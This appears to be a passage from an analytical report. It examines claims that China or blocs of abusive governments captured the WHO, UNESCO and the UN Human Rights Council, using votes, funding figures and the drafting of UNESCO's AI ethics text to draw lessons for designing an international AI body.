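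The WHO's lack of power over China doesn't fully explain its conduct in 2020. It had no more power in 2003, during the outbreak of SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, openly criticized Beijing's secrecy, and the WHO advised travellers to stay away from parts of China. Beijing dismissed its health minister that April and started to report more fully. Tedros could therefore have chosen a similar approach. The one he took helped to get foreign experts into China in February 2020, but it never secured the early sequences or the laboratory records.

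The exclusion of Taiwan comes closest to capture. The WHO's constitution sets the goal of health for "all peoples", and keeping the health service of 23 million people out of its meetings is hard to reconcile with that goal. But China achieved this through the member states, most of which recognize Beijing and decline each year to put Taiwan's participation on the assembly's agenda, so it did not need to control the staff. China's influence on this subject is real, but it took decades of diplomacy to win and is little evidence that China could steer the WHO on other matters.

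Evidence that Beijing asked officials to delay the declaration, and that they then did so without the experts' advice, would change this assessment. So would a pattern of the WHO treating other secretive governments more harshly than China in similar outbreaks. The critics would also have a better case if the WHO had been able to demand data from China and had chosen not to. It had no such power, so its restraint in January 2020 is weak evidence of loyalty. An AI body that needed the host government's consent to enter a data centre would be similarly tempted to praise the host.

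### The American case

President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His order, *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (Federal Register, 2025), accuses the WHO of mishandling COVID-19 and other health crises, failing to adopt urgent reforms, and being unable to show independence from the "inappropriate political influence" of member states, though it names none of them in that sentence. A year later, the secretaries of state and health went further in HHS's *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health*, describing the WHO's agenda as "driven by nations hostile to American interests" and accusing the organization of obstructing the sharing of information that could have saved lives.

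Some of the WHO's mistakes seem to have had nothing to do with China. Telegraph India's *US completes exit from WHO, leaving behind $130 million in unpaid dues* reports that the WHO at one point advised people against wearing masks, and that it took until 2024 to officially reverse its position that COVID-19 wasn't airborne. Both errors support the charge of mishandling, but neither obviously benefited China. In their statement, the secretaries also blame "WHO-driven restrictions" for ruining small businesses, while the WHO replies that it never recommended lockdowns, mask mandates or vaccine mandates.

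The complaint about money is partly misleading. The order says that China has three times the American population but contributes "nearly 90 percent less". WHO members pay compulsory dues, set mainly by national income, and can also make voluntary contributions. HHS's *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* puts the American average at about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions. China's dues were about $88 million in 2024–25, judging by the increase reported in 송's Korean article *中, 美 탈퇴한 WHO 최대 공여국 됐지만 역할 대체 어려워*. On dues alone, China paid about a fifth less than the American average. The gap approaches 90 per cent only if voluntary contributions, which Washington chose to make, are included.

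Dues are based on income because they are meant to reflect what each country can afford. A scale based on population would make India pay more than the United States. Washington could reasonably argue that China's voluntary donations are too small for an economy of its size, but the WHO can't compel China to give more.

### Leaving without a clear exit

The first Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal from the WHO on 6 July 2020, and President Biden cancelled it on his first day in office. The US government considers the second notice to have taken effect on 22 January 2026. It ended its funding, recalled its staff and stopped taking part in committees. The same month, it moved to leave dozens of other international bodies, including the UN's climate convention.

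Whether the United States has legally left is less clear. The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice if it met its financial obligations for that year. The notice period has expired, but Washington has not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025, about $260 million, according to The Standard's *WHO kicks off annual assembly amid hantavirus, Ebola crises* (2026). Telegraph India puts the debt at more than $130 million, about half that, so it probably counts only one of the two years.

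A State Department official denied that American law makes payment a condition of leaving. Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law at Georgetown University, called the exit "a clear violation of US law" but expected Trump to get away with it, according to Prothom Alo's *US withdraws from the World Health Organization*. The WHO has avoided a ruling. According to a notice on WHO pages, the American notification is still "pending consideration" by its governing bodies. Diplomats told the news agency AFP that there was broad agreement to keep the question vague.

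Argentina is the only state to have followed the US. Its president, Javier Milei, also blamed the WHO's handling of the pandemic, and his government's notice reached the UN on 17 March 2025. In May 2026 the WHO's assembly merely "noted" it, adding that no further action was desirable at that stage. TAG24's *Argentina takes another big step in WHO withdrawal* reports that the members had used the same words in 1950, after the Soviet Union and several allies declared that they no longer considered themselves members. Those states later returned and made a token payment for the years they had missed. Info San Pedro's *La OMS se dio por notificada de la salida de la Argentina* reports that the delegates struck out a passage recognizing Argentina's withdrawal as effective. Milei's ministers still celebrated the decision as official confirmation of the withdrawal.

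In practice, a powerful state could leave when it wanted to, because the WHO could not collect the debt or make American officials attend meetings. The lack of a withdrawal clause left people uncertain about who counted as a member and who still owed money. A treaty for an AI body could settle both questions in advance. Leaving also has disadvantages for the state that leaves. American officials admit that they have not worked out how to replace some of the early warning data they used to get from other countries through the WHO.

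### Who chooses the director-general

Some American conservatives trace the WHO's behaviour to Tedros's election. *‘A Healthy Reset’* (Johnson, 2025), a Daily Signal article, says that China sponsored his selection. Ethiopia nominated Tedros, its former foreign minister, and the African Union supported him. In 2017 he defeated the British candidate, David Nabarro, by 133 votes to 50 in the final round. The ballot was secret, so nobody can show how China voted or whom it persuaded. But China had only one vote, and the rules required two-thirds of those voting. Even if China campaigned for him, he won because more than 130 governments voted for him. In 2022 he stood unopposed, with France and Germany among the states that nominated him.

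The next election, in May 2027, will be a better test. China has nominated Li Song, a former health official responsible for women and children, according to Qazinform's *WHO names candidates for director-general*. She has six rivals, including Indonesia's health minister and the WHO's regional directors for Europe and the Eastern Mediterranean. The 34-member executive board will shortlist five candidates, interview them and send up to three to the assembly. A small board is easier to lobby than the whole membership, but the assembly makes the final choice. If all 194 members voted, a winner would need 130 votes, and 65 members could block any candidate. By leaving, the United States has given up its vote and its ability to lobby from inside.

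The administration also complains that none of the WHO's nine leaders since 1948 has been American, although the United States paid the most and lent the organization many experts. A Chinese nominee, Margaret Chan of Hong Kong, led it for the ten years before Tedros. Whether an official's nationality affects decisions is a separate question, which researchers have tested across the UN system.

### The pandemic agreement

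The treaty that members negotiated after COVID-19 is a test case for the fear that a majority could impose duties on a minority. Slovakia asked for a vote, and on 19 May 2025 a committee of the whole membership approved the treaty by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, including Russia and Iran as well as Israel, Italy and Poland. The full assembly adopted it the next day without a vote. The United States had already stopped negotiating, as Trump's order required, and took no part.

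A treaty of this kind needs a two-thirds majority in the assembly and binds only the states that ratify it, so a state that is outvoted can stay out. The agreement needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Nothing in it lets the WHO's secretariat "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies, and the clause specifically rules out orders to impose lockdowns, require vaccination or ban travellers.

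This protection also makes it harder for the WHO to get information from uncooperative governments. The US government accuses the WHO of failing to get the truth out of China in 2020, and the remedy would be a stronger power to demand data and inspect. But the order containing this accusation also ended American participation in talks on the pandemic agreement and on changes to the health regulations. Washington could consistently argue that it would never trust the WHO in particular with more power, but it cannot expect a WHO without power over governments to force information out of the least cooperative one.

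The hardest part of the treaty, an annex, is still unfinished. Under it, countries would share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and receive vaccines and medicines in return. Participating manufacturers would reserve about a fifth of their output during a pandemic for the WHO to distribute, some of it free. Rich and developing countries disagree over the terms, and negotiators were still working on them in September 2026, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). This arrangement resembles the duty to share technology that frontier states fear in an AI treaty. So far, rich states have been able to hold up the annex without a veto, by refusing to agree.

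In October 2026 the UN General Assembly also adopted a declaration on pandemics over the opposition of the United States, Israel and Argentina. It had the support of 153 states, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026). Like other Assembly declarations, it is not legally binding.

### Money after the American exit

The United States had supplied nearly a fifth of the WHO's budget. Its money paid for about half of the tuberculosis work and three-quarters of the programmes on HIV and sexually transmitted diseases, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. The WHO cut its budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. It had 9,401 employees at the start of 2025 and lost 2,371 within about half a year, according to internal documents that Reuters obtained and 林 cites. By May 2026 Tedros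 expected to have funding for 90 per cent of the basic budget.

China now pays the most dues of any WHO member, $138 million a year, 송 reports in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. The article calls this just over 20 per cent of the WHO's budget, but it must mean 20 per cent of all dues, because $138 million is less than 7 per cent of $2.1 billion, half of the two-year budget of $4.2 billion. China's dues rose mostly because the formula for setting them follows national income, so the rise is little evidence of Beijing's intentions.

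Voluntary contributions are better evidence of intentions, because governments choose how much to give and often what to spend it on. China ranked only tenth among voluntary donors, and The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that its donations stayed low in 2025. In May 2025 China promised $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, about 15 per cent of what the United States used to provide. Seventeen months later, 林 reported, there was still no record of a payment. Newtalk, the Taiwanese outlet that published the article, has little reason to favour Beijing, and a payment could have gone unrecorded, but China's low ranking is consistent with the report.

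If funding gave members control of the WHO, the United States would have been best placed to exercise it. Tedros told the executive board in February 2026 that he wanted an organization that is "no longer a contractor to the biggest donors", according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026). He asked members to keep raising their dues until these cover half the budget. Higher dues would make the WHO less dependent on any one government's goodwill, but under the present formula they would also increase China's share of total funding.

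## UNESCO: three US departures and an AI ethics text written without Washington

The United States has also left UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, twice, and its third notice takes effect on 31 December 2026. UNESCO's constitution, unlike the WHO's, has an exit clause. Membership ends on 31 December of the year after a government gives notice, and the government still owes its unpaid dues. Because of this delay, some accounts date the first American exit to 1983 and others to 1984.

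UNESCO's members commissioned, negotiated and adopted a global text on the ethics of AI during the second US absence, when Washington had no vote.

### Why the United States left and came back

President Reagan gave notice in December 1983 that the US would leave UNESCO. His administration regarded the organization as mismanaged, corrupt and a tool of Soviet interests, according to *US rejoins the UNESCO. What's China got to do with it?*, an Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor. The administration also complained of "extraneous" politicization, as quoted in TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history*. In one dispute, developing countries, with Soviet support, wanted UNESCO to correct the dominance of Western news agencies, and Western governments feared that this would give states a licence to control journalists.

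George W. Bush brought the United States back into UNESCO in 2003. He cited better management, the need to support education worldwide and the use of soft power against extremism, according to NE Global's *United States to again withdraw from UNESCO* (2025).

The first Trump administration gave notice in October 2017, and the United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018. *The United States Withdraws From UNESCO* (Nauert, 2017), the State Department's statement, cited mounting arrears, the need for fundamental reform and "continuing anti-Israel bias". Washington wanted to stay on as an observer. The United States rejoined under President Biden in 2023, mainly to counter China.

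The second Trump administration gave notice on 22 July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO. In *The United States Withdraws from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural* (2025), the U.S. State Department accused UNESCO of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes" and of focusing too much on the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members set in 2015. It also objected to Palestine's membership, which it blamed for anti-Israel rhetoric. It did not mention China or AI, or accuse any government of controlling UNESCO. The United States remains a full member until the end of 2026, and news reports have shown no sign that the decision has changed.

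### The 2011 vote on Palestine

Palestine applied to join the UN itself in September 2011, but the United States could veto its application in the Security Council. No country has a veto in UNESCO, which a state outside the UN can join if the executive board recommends it and two-thirds of the members voting in the General Conference, UNESCO's assembly, agree. On 31 October 2011 the Conference admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions.

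Abstentions did not count, so Palestine needed 81 of 121 votes. If they had counted, it would have needed 116 of 173 and fallen nine short. Among US allies, Canada, Germany and Israel voted no with the United States, France voted yes, and Britain and Japan abstained.

A US law from the 1990s forbids funding for UN agencies that admit Palestine as a full member, and it gave the president no power to make exceptions, so the Obama administration stopped paying UNESCO at once. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Blinken seeks US funds for UNESCO to counter China*, the United States had been contributing about $80 million a year, or 22 per cent of the agency's budget.

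Under UNESCO's rules, a member loses its vote in the General Conference when it owes more than its dues for the current year and the year before. The United States passed that limit in 2013 and lost its vote without a majority of members having to approve the penalty.

The US debt to UNESCO eventually reached $619 million, nearly eight years of dues at the old rate. The State Department complained about the arrears in 2017, although US law had prevented it from paying them.

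This is the clearest case so far of the United States losing a vote on something it cared about. The defeat was fair, since the majority followed the admission rules and would have admitted another applicant with as much support. The vote also imposed no duty on Washington. UNESCO lost American money, and the United States lost its voting rights, because of a law that Congress had presumably meant as a deterrent. The law did not stop 107 governments from voting for admission, and it then left the United States with less influence over how UNESCO treated Israel.

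Some later decisions better support the complaint about bias. In 2016 the executive board adopted a resolution on Jerusalem that referred to the holy site Jews call the Temple Mount only by its Muslim names. Audrey Azoulay, who became director-general in 2017, then worked with Israeli, Jordanian and Palestinian diplomats to agree on such texts in advance. In 2023 Richard Verma, a deputy secretary of state, acknowledged progress in depoliticizing the debates on the Middle East. The State Department's 2025 statement cites no decision on Israel more recent than Palestine's admission in 2011.

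### How UNESCO drafted its AI text

UNESCO's General Conference asked for an international text on AI ethics in November 2019, less than a year after the United States had left. A group of experts appointed by the director-general wrote a first version between March and May 2020. UNESCO then consulted the public and received more than 50,000 comments. The experts finished their revision on 7 September 2020, and UNESCO sent it to governments as the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

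Government representatives then negotiated the text and approved it as UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on 25 June 2021. The General Conference adopted the final version on 23 November. UNESCO reports that all 193 members accepted it by acclamation, so there was no roll call. Americans could respond to the public consultation, but the US government had no vote at any stage.

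The differences between the experts' draft and UNESCO's final *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) are the best evidence of what governments wanted.

| Subject | Experts' draft, September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No ban | AI "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" |
| Legal force | States should apply the text | States should apply it "on a voluntary basis" |
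| International law | States should develop a legal framework for cooperation | The chapter on cooperation contains no such call |
| Poorer countries | Advanced countries have an "obligation of solidarity" | They have a "responsibility of solidarity" |
| Monitoring of AI | By governments, companies, "independent civil society" and others | By "relevant stakeholders as appropriate" |
| Equal dignity | List includes sexual orientation and gender identity | List omits both, but adds race and "any other grounds" |
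| Harmful content | AI should not spread "anti-democratic ideas" | AI should not spread disinformation or disrupt freedom of expression |

### Signs of authoritarian influence

The ban on surveillance is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing controlled the drafting. Critics commonly associate social scoring, the use of data to rate people's conduct, with China. Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official who led the work, said that these technologies are invasive and infringe on human rights, although she named no country, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. Neither version of the text shows who proposed the ban, but it appeared only after the experts had handed their draft to governments, and China did not stop it.

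Other parts of the final text also run against the interests of a surveillance state. It recommends that governments that buy AI for policing, welfare or the courts let independent data protection authorities monitor its effects, and that people be able to see and erase their personal data, with some exceptions. It also recommends that decisions that are hard to reverse rest with a human.

Two of the changes do look like concessions to authoritarian governments. The final text no longer gives independent civil society a named role in monitoring AI, and it leaves out sexual orientation and gender identity. But many elected governments would have supported the second change, perhaps including the current American one. The text also confirms that states may regulate data "generated within or passing through their territories". China and Russia favour that principle, but the European Union's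 privacy law rests on a similar one.

The word "harmony" in the experts' draft probably did not come from China, though Chinese officials use it often. It appeared in a chapter on "living in harmony and peace", which also described each person as part of a greater whole that is diminished when others are diminished. That description closely follows the South African archbishop Desmond Tutu's account of ubuntu, an African ethic of shared humanity. Governments later removed "harmony" from the text.

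China may have accepted the ban because it did not have to change anything to comply. IAPP's *UNESCO approves AI ethics recommendations* relays a Politico report that China backed the text. The Recommendation is voluntary, and the paragraph with the ban defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, so a government can claim that its own cameras serve a narrower purpose. China had also published its own ethical guidelines for AI more than a month earlier. The text is therefore good evidence that China did not dictate the wording, but it does little to show that UNESCO can restrain China.

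Bias would be easier to hide in how UNESCO's staff apply the text. Under the Recommendation, they are to develop one method for assessing how ready a country is to apply it and another for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems. The charge of influence would be stronger if assessors asked searching questions about police cameras in one country and skipped them in another. But progress in applying the text has been slow. In June 2025, analysts still thought it was far from a universal framework that governments could act on, according to The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025).

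### The case for returning and the case for leaving

In March 2023 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, asked the Senate for $150 million to rejoin UNESCO. "They are working on rules, norms and standards for artificial intelligence," he said. He warned that China was the largest contributor while the United States was "not even at the table". John Bass, a senior State Department official, added that UNESCO shapes how countries teach science and technology. China's foreign ministry replied that international organizations are not arenas for geopolitical games, as Wang (2023) reported in the state newspaper China Daily.

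Blinken's claim described the past poorly. UNESCO had adopted its main AI text sixteen months earlier, and China had been unable to keep out a ban on practices that critics associate with the Chinese government. China's position as UNESCO's largest contributor proves little, as at the WHO, since it reached that position partly because the United States had stopped paying.

The vote on readmission also counts against him, because China could not keep its main rival out of an organization it was supposedly taking over. China's ambassador to UNESCO, Jin Yang, said in June 2023 that his country appreciated the efforts to bring the United States back. Later that month China voted against readmission, along with Russia, Iran, North Korea and the Palestinian delegation. They lost 132 to 10, according to Zhuang's *Eye on AI as US-China rivalry enters new frontier with Unesco policymaking*.

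A narrower version of the 2023 argument is more convincing. UNESCO negotiates texts by consensus, so only members that attend can hold out for a sentence. Its staff continue to interpret the Recommendation and advise governments that have few AI experts. UNESCO also helped screen candidates for the UN's AI panel. American diplomats would be more likely to notice a slant in this work if the US were a member.

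The case for leaving has little to do with any of this. The State Department's reasons in 2025 concerned values, development policy and Israel. Leaving will not undo Palestine's membership, just as the 2018 departure did not. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) points out that Democratic as well as Republican administrations have opposed that membership, so the two parties differ less over the grievance than over whether to pursue it from inside UNESCO.

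The administration could still make a consistent case for staying out of UNESCO's work on AI. The Recommendation binds nobody, American companies do not need UNESCO's approval, and members have to pay dues. On that view, a Chinese success at UNESCO would not matter much. The negotiations of 2019 to 2021 give this some support, since the resulting text was tolerable for Washington even though it took no part. But European governments did take part, and this is only one text. The case would be weaker if UNESCO's methods became a condition for loans or government contracts.

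Leaving also gives the United States less leverage than it once did. Euronews' Arabic service put the American share at about 8 per cent of UNESCO's annual budget in 2025. The older figure of 22 per cent probably covers only compulsory dues, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. Azoulay said UNESCO had expected the decision and prepared for it.

### The review of all memberships

The notice to UNESCO was part of a wider review. On 4 February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14199, which confirmed that the United States would stay out of the Human Rights Council and ordered an early review of US membership in UNESCO. It also required the secretary of state to review every intergovernmental organization the United States belonged to and supported, and every treaty it had joined.

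Trump acted on the findings on 7 January 2026. In a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), he told departments to leave 66 bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. For UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. Pulver's *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations and treaties* reported that the administration accused the organizations of putting "globalist agendas" ahead of American priorities or of working inefficiently. The memorandum gives no separate reason for leaving each body.

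Most of the 66 have little to do with AI. They include bodies on cotton, tropical timber and piracy in Asia. A handful deal with digital policy:

- The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet.
- The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise helps countries to build defences against cyberattacks.
- The UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) supports a UN commission on science and technology, which chose AI as a priority theme for 2025–26.
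- The UN University is a network of research institutes, some of which study AI policy.
- The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs houses the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting on internet policy.

None of these forums can regulate AI, but UNCTAD's commission is the most useful example of how one can still matter. China sent its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of its principles for governing AI, to the commission's November 2025 meeting, according to UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025). The commission is not on Trump's list, so American delegates may still be able to respond there, but the United States would have no part in UNCTAD, which prepares the meetings.

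Trump's list leaves out the organizations that probably matter most to American technology companies. It does not include the ITU or the OECD, the organization of mostly rich countries that adopted its own AI principles in 2019. The UN's AI panel and the Global Dialogue are also missing. The list is not final, as the memorandum describes the review as continuing. ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel in latest shift* (2026) reported that the United States also left a European anti-corruption body in September 2026.

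Fear of authoritarian influence cannot explain all of these choices. The Freedom Online Coalition exists to oppose online censorship and surveillance, and neither China nor Russia is a member. By leaving, the United States gave up its place among the governments most likely to share its objections to Chinese or Russian proposals on AI.

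## The UN Human Rights Council: how governments that violate rights win seats

The February 2025 order that began the wider review also kept the United States out of the UN Human Rights Council, whose 47 member governments meet in Geneva to promote and protect human rights. The Council can appoint investigators and condemn a government by name, but it cannot punish anyone. Critics say that governments that abuse their own people win seats and then shield one another, which would be capture by a bloc rather than by a single state.

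### Why the Council replaced the Commission

The Council's predecessor, the Commission on Human Rights, was founded in 1946 and drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Sachs (2003), in *Sins of Commission*, lists China, Cuba, Libya, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Syria and Vietnam among the highly repressive governments that sat on the Commission in 2002, all nominated by their regional neighbours.

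These governments had reasons to want seats. According to Human Rights Watch (2001), Cuba, backed by repressive allies, proposed barring the Commission's investigators from publishing their findings until its annual session had received them, which would have caused long delays. In 2005 Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, wrote that states had sought membership "to protect themselves against criticism or to criticize others". *Preferences or blocks?* (Hug and Lukács, 2010) reports a 2008 study by Edwards and colleagues, which found that countries with poor records were more likely to be elected to the Commission than countries with good ones. Edwards and colleagues suggested that a seat let a government steer the agenda towards other states and shield itself from investigation.

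John Bolton, the US ambassador to the UN, asked for a new Human Rights Council of about fifteen members, all with good human rights records, according to Universal Rights Group's *Human Rights Council elections*. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The United Nations Human Rights Council* recounts that the United States also wanted to require candidates to win the support of two-thirds of the General Assembly and to bar any state under Security Council sanctions for human rights abuses. Many developing countries wanted a body open to every state and about as large as the Commission, which had 53 members.

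The Assembly settled on a council of 47 members, with seats open to all UN member states. It approved the plan in March 2006 by 170 votes to 4, with 3 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Human Rights Council*, 2006). The United States, Israel, the Marshall Islands and Palau voted against it.

Only a set of criteria survived from the American proposals. When governments vote, they "shall take into account" each candidate's contribution to human rights and its voluntary pledges, according to the text reproduced by CRIN, a children's rights network. Members must "uphold the highest standards", but the resolution does not define those standards or give anyone the job of rejecting a candidate that falls short. Because the ballot is secret, no government has to explain its choice.

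### How a government wins a seat

Each year the Assembly fills about a third of the seats for three-year terms. The seats belong to five regional groups: 13 to Africa, 13 to Asia and the Pacific, 8 to Latin America and the Caribbean, 7 to Western Europe and others, and 6 to Eastern Europe, according to Xinhua's *15 states elected as members of UN Human Rights Council* (2026). After two terms in a row, a government must step down for a time.

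Every UN member votes on the candidates of every region. Each delegation can write down as many names as the region has vacancies, or fewer. To win, a candidate needs votes from 97 of the 193 members, a majority, and must also finish high enough to take one of the region's seats. A blank space on the ballot therefore counts against a candidate, unlike an abstention in an ordinary vote.

This rule gave reformers some hope. In *Will the Human Rights Council Have Better Membership* (2006), Moss argued that a regional group could no longer dictate the result even if it put forward only as many candidates as it had seats (a closed or clean slate), because each candidate had to win its own majority.

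The 2013 election included an uncontested race in Asia and a contested one in Latin America. Asia had four serious candidates for four seats. Vietnam won 184 votes, China 176, the Maldives 164 and Saudi Arabia 140, according to UN Watch's *Results of Elections to 2014-2016 UN Human Rights Council*. To keep Saudi Arabia out, another 44 delegations would have had to leave its name off their ballots, with no rival to vote for instead. Latin America had three candidates for two seats, but competition did not keep out Cuba, a one-party state, which won 148 votes. Mexico won 135, and Uruguay, one of the most democratic countries in the region, lost with 93.

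Competition has since done more to keep governments that violate rights off the Council. In October 2023 Russia stood against Bulgaria and Albania for two Eastern European seats and came last with 83 votes, to Bulgaria's 160 and Albania's 123. A year later Saudi Arabia came sixth in a race for five seats. Its 117 votes were twenty more than the required majority and would have won it a seat on a closed slate, but the Marshall Islands had 124. The Universal Rights Group saw Russia's defeat as proof that governments were applying the 2006 criteria. The war in Ukraine is a simpler explanation, although the two explanations are hard to separate.

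The two-thirds threshold that Washington wanted in 2006 would have done little to keep such governments out. It would now require 129 votes in the Assembly, and every winner in 2013 had more than that, including Saudi Arabia and Cuba. In 2021, when 18 candidates stood for 18 seats, the lowest vote total was 144, according to ISHR's *HRC results show need for competition in Human Rights Council elections*. The rule would have made it harder for Albania and the Marshall Islands to win the seats that later kept Russia and Saudi Arabia out.

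### Why so few races are contested

Chilton and Golan-Vilella (2016), in *Did the Creation of the United Nations Human Rights Council Produce a Better "Jury"?*, counted candidates in the first seven Council elections, from 2006 to 2012. In 21 of the 35 regional races, there were only as many candidates as seats. In contested races in the Asian and Western groups, the winners usually had better human rights records than the losers.

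The two latest elections were uncontested. In October 2025, 14 candidates ran for 14 seats, and the Assembly elected all of them, including Angola, Egypt, Iraq, Pakistan and Vietnam. The World and Vietnam Report's *Vietnam re-elected to the United Nations Human Rights Council* reports that Vietnam won 180 votes, the most in its group. On 13 October 2026, the Assembly filled 15 seats from 15 candidates. Burundi, Kuwait, Japan, Ghana, Brazil and the Dominican Republic kept their seats, and the newcomers included Germany, Ireland, Nigeria and Ukraine. Ukraine won 162 votes, according to UA.News' *The UN General Assembly has elected Ukraine to the Human Rights Council* (2026).

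The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva group that campaigns for contested elections, called the vote a mockery. ISHR's *Uncontested vote lands 15 new States at the UN Human Rights Council* (2026) lists it as the sixth election with no contested race, after 2008, 2009, 2018, 2021 and 2025. The correct total is probably five, because Chilton and Golan-Vilella's figures show contests in three regions in 2008 and two in 2009, but none in 2010.

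Abusive governments win seats partly because they want them more than other governments do. Hillel Neuer, director of UN Watch, a group that often criticizes the UN's treatment of Israel, told Miami Herald columnist Oppenheimer that a country like Costa Rica has less motive to run than a dictatorship with abuses to hide. He also said that dictatorships trade votes with democracies.

Democracies also favor uncontested elections to the Council. Germany and Ireland had no rivals in 2026. When the United States wanted to return to the Council in 2021, it asked Italy to step aside, according to Dialogue Initiatives' *How States are Undermining the UN Human Rights Council*. A Western government that wants a safe seat for itself is in a weak position to demand contested elections in Africa or Asia.

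### What kind of members this produces

Chilton and Golan-Vilella compared members with other states on a human rights score that combines thirteen sources and corrects for changes in reporting over time. The scale runs from about -3 to 3. In the Commission's last eight years, members scored on average 0.57 below non-members. From 2006 to 2013, under the Council, the gap was 0.37. So the reform helped, but members still had worse records on average. African members, however, had slightly better records than other African states, while Asian members had much worse records than other Asian states.

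The improvement may not have lasted. A later analysis, foraus' *UN Human Rights Council Members*, uses an updated version of the same scores and finds that members' records have worsened since about 2014 and remain below the world average.

After the October 2018 election, Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, rated 22 of the Council's members Free, 10 Partly Free and 14 Not Free. In 2023, 14 members were again rated Not Free, according to Diplomatic Courier's *How serial rights abusers are elected to the Human Rights Council*. Of the 14 states elected in October 2025, at least four (Angola, Egypt, Iraq and Vietnam) have long been rated Not Free.

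Fourteen governments out of 47 are a large minority, but they cannot pass or defeat anything if the others vote against them. They need ten more votes for a majority of the whole Council. If a bloc of abusive governments controls the Council's decisions, it does so with the help of governments that Freedom House rates as at least partly free.

### What the majority has done

Five votes from 2021 and 2022 show how far that help extends.

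| Date | Proposal | Yes | No | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Continue the inquiry into the war in Yemen | 18 | 21 | 7 | Rejected |
| March 2022 | Investigate abuses in Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 32 | 2 | 13 | Adopted |
| 6 October 2022 | Hold a debate on China's Xinjiang region | 17 | 19 | 11 | Rejected |
| 7 October 2022 | Appoint an expert to monitor human rights in Russia | 17 | 6 | 24 | Adopted |
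| November 2022 | Investigate Iran's repression of protests | 25 | 6 | 16 | Adopted |

The Xinjiang vote is the best evidence for the critics. Five weeks earlier, the UN's own human rights office had reported that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims there might amount to crimes against humanity. The proposal asked only for a debate, and the Council rejected it. Refusing to discuss such a report favoured China, a powerful member, and is hard to reconcile with the Council's purpose.

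China also had help from governments that are not dictatorships. Indonesia, Namibia and Senegal voted no, and Argentina, Brazil, India and Mexico abstained. Three more yes votes from the eleven abstainers would have carried the motion. The next day, the same number of yes votes was enough to appoint an expert on Russia, because most of the governments that had opposed a debate on China abstained. Russia had the same vote in the Assembly as China and a similar wish to avoid scrutiny, but China had far more trade and investment to offer.

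China also applies pressure more directly. Voss-Kyeck, an expert quoted in DW's *UN Human Rights Council puts abusers in guardian role*, said that diplomats and staff of the UN human rights office had received threats, including evening calls to their private numbers, and that no country was as aggressive as China in trying to avoid criticism. This is one person's account, though she said the threats were well documented.

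The Yemen vote suggests that a government can weaken the Council's scrutiny without holding a seat. Saudi Arabia, whose coalition was fighting in Yemen, had failed to win a seat in 2020, yet human rights groups blamed its lobbying when the inquiry ended. Keeping abusers off the Council may therefore protect it less than reformers hope.

### The standing item on Israel

In 2007 the Council made the situation in the occupied Palestinian territories a permanent item on its agenda (item 7). No other country or conflict has its own item, and the Council discusses abuses everywhere else under a general one.

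The Council's votes focused heavily on Israel from the start. Hug and Lukács list the votes of its first four years, including those on amendments, and label eighteen as concerning Israel and about ten as concerning all other named countries together. *Trojan horses in liberal international organizations?*, a study of votes from 2006 to 2021, counts 29 resolutions aimed at Israel, 30 at Syria, 10 at Belarus and 7 at Iran. The figure for Israel is probably too low, because it seems to leave out many texts about the Palestinian territories. China, Cuba and Saudi Arabia do not appear in the study's list.

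Item 7 fails the test of swapping the two sides, because a body that treated like cases alike would give a separate agenda item to every long occupation or to none. Israel's conduct in the territories may well deserve close attention, and the majority broke no rule by giving it a separate item. Even so, the American complaint about bias is stronger here than it was at UNESCO.

### Blocs or shared interests

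Hug and Lukács studied about 70 contested votes in the Council's first four years. The EU's members were on the losing side in 48 of them. They lost 18 of the 20 votes on resolutions proposed by Cuba and 18 of the 23 on resolutions proposed by Pakistan. They won five of the seven votes on resolutions proposed by an EU country.

These figures make the Council look more divided than it was, since it adopted about three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote. Many of the contested ones dealt with foreign debt, economic sanctions or the nationality of staff in the UN human rights office. On such questions a poor democracy may have its own reasons to vote with Cuba. Resolutions against the "defamation of religions" were more troubling, because governments could use them to defend blasphemy laws. Pakistan dropped that campaign in 2011 in favour of a text on religious intolerance that the Council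 adopted without a vote.

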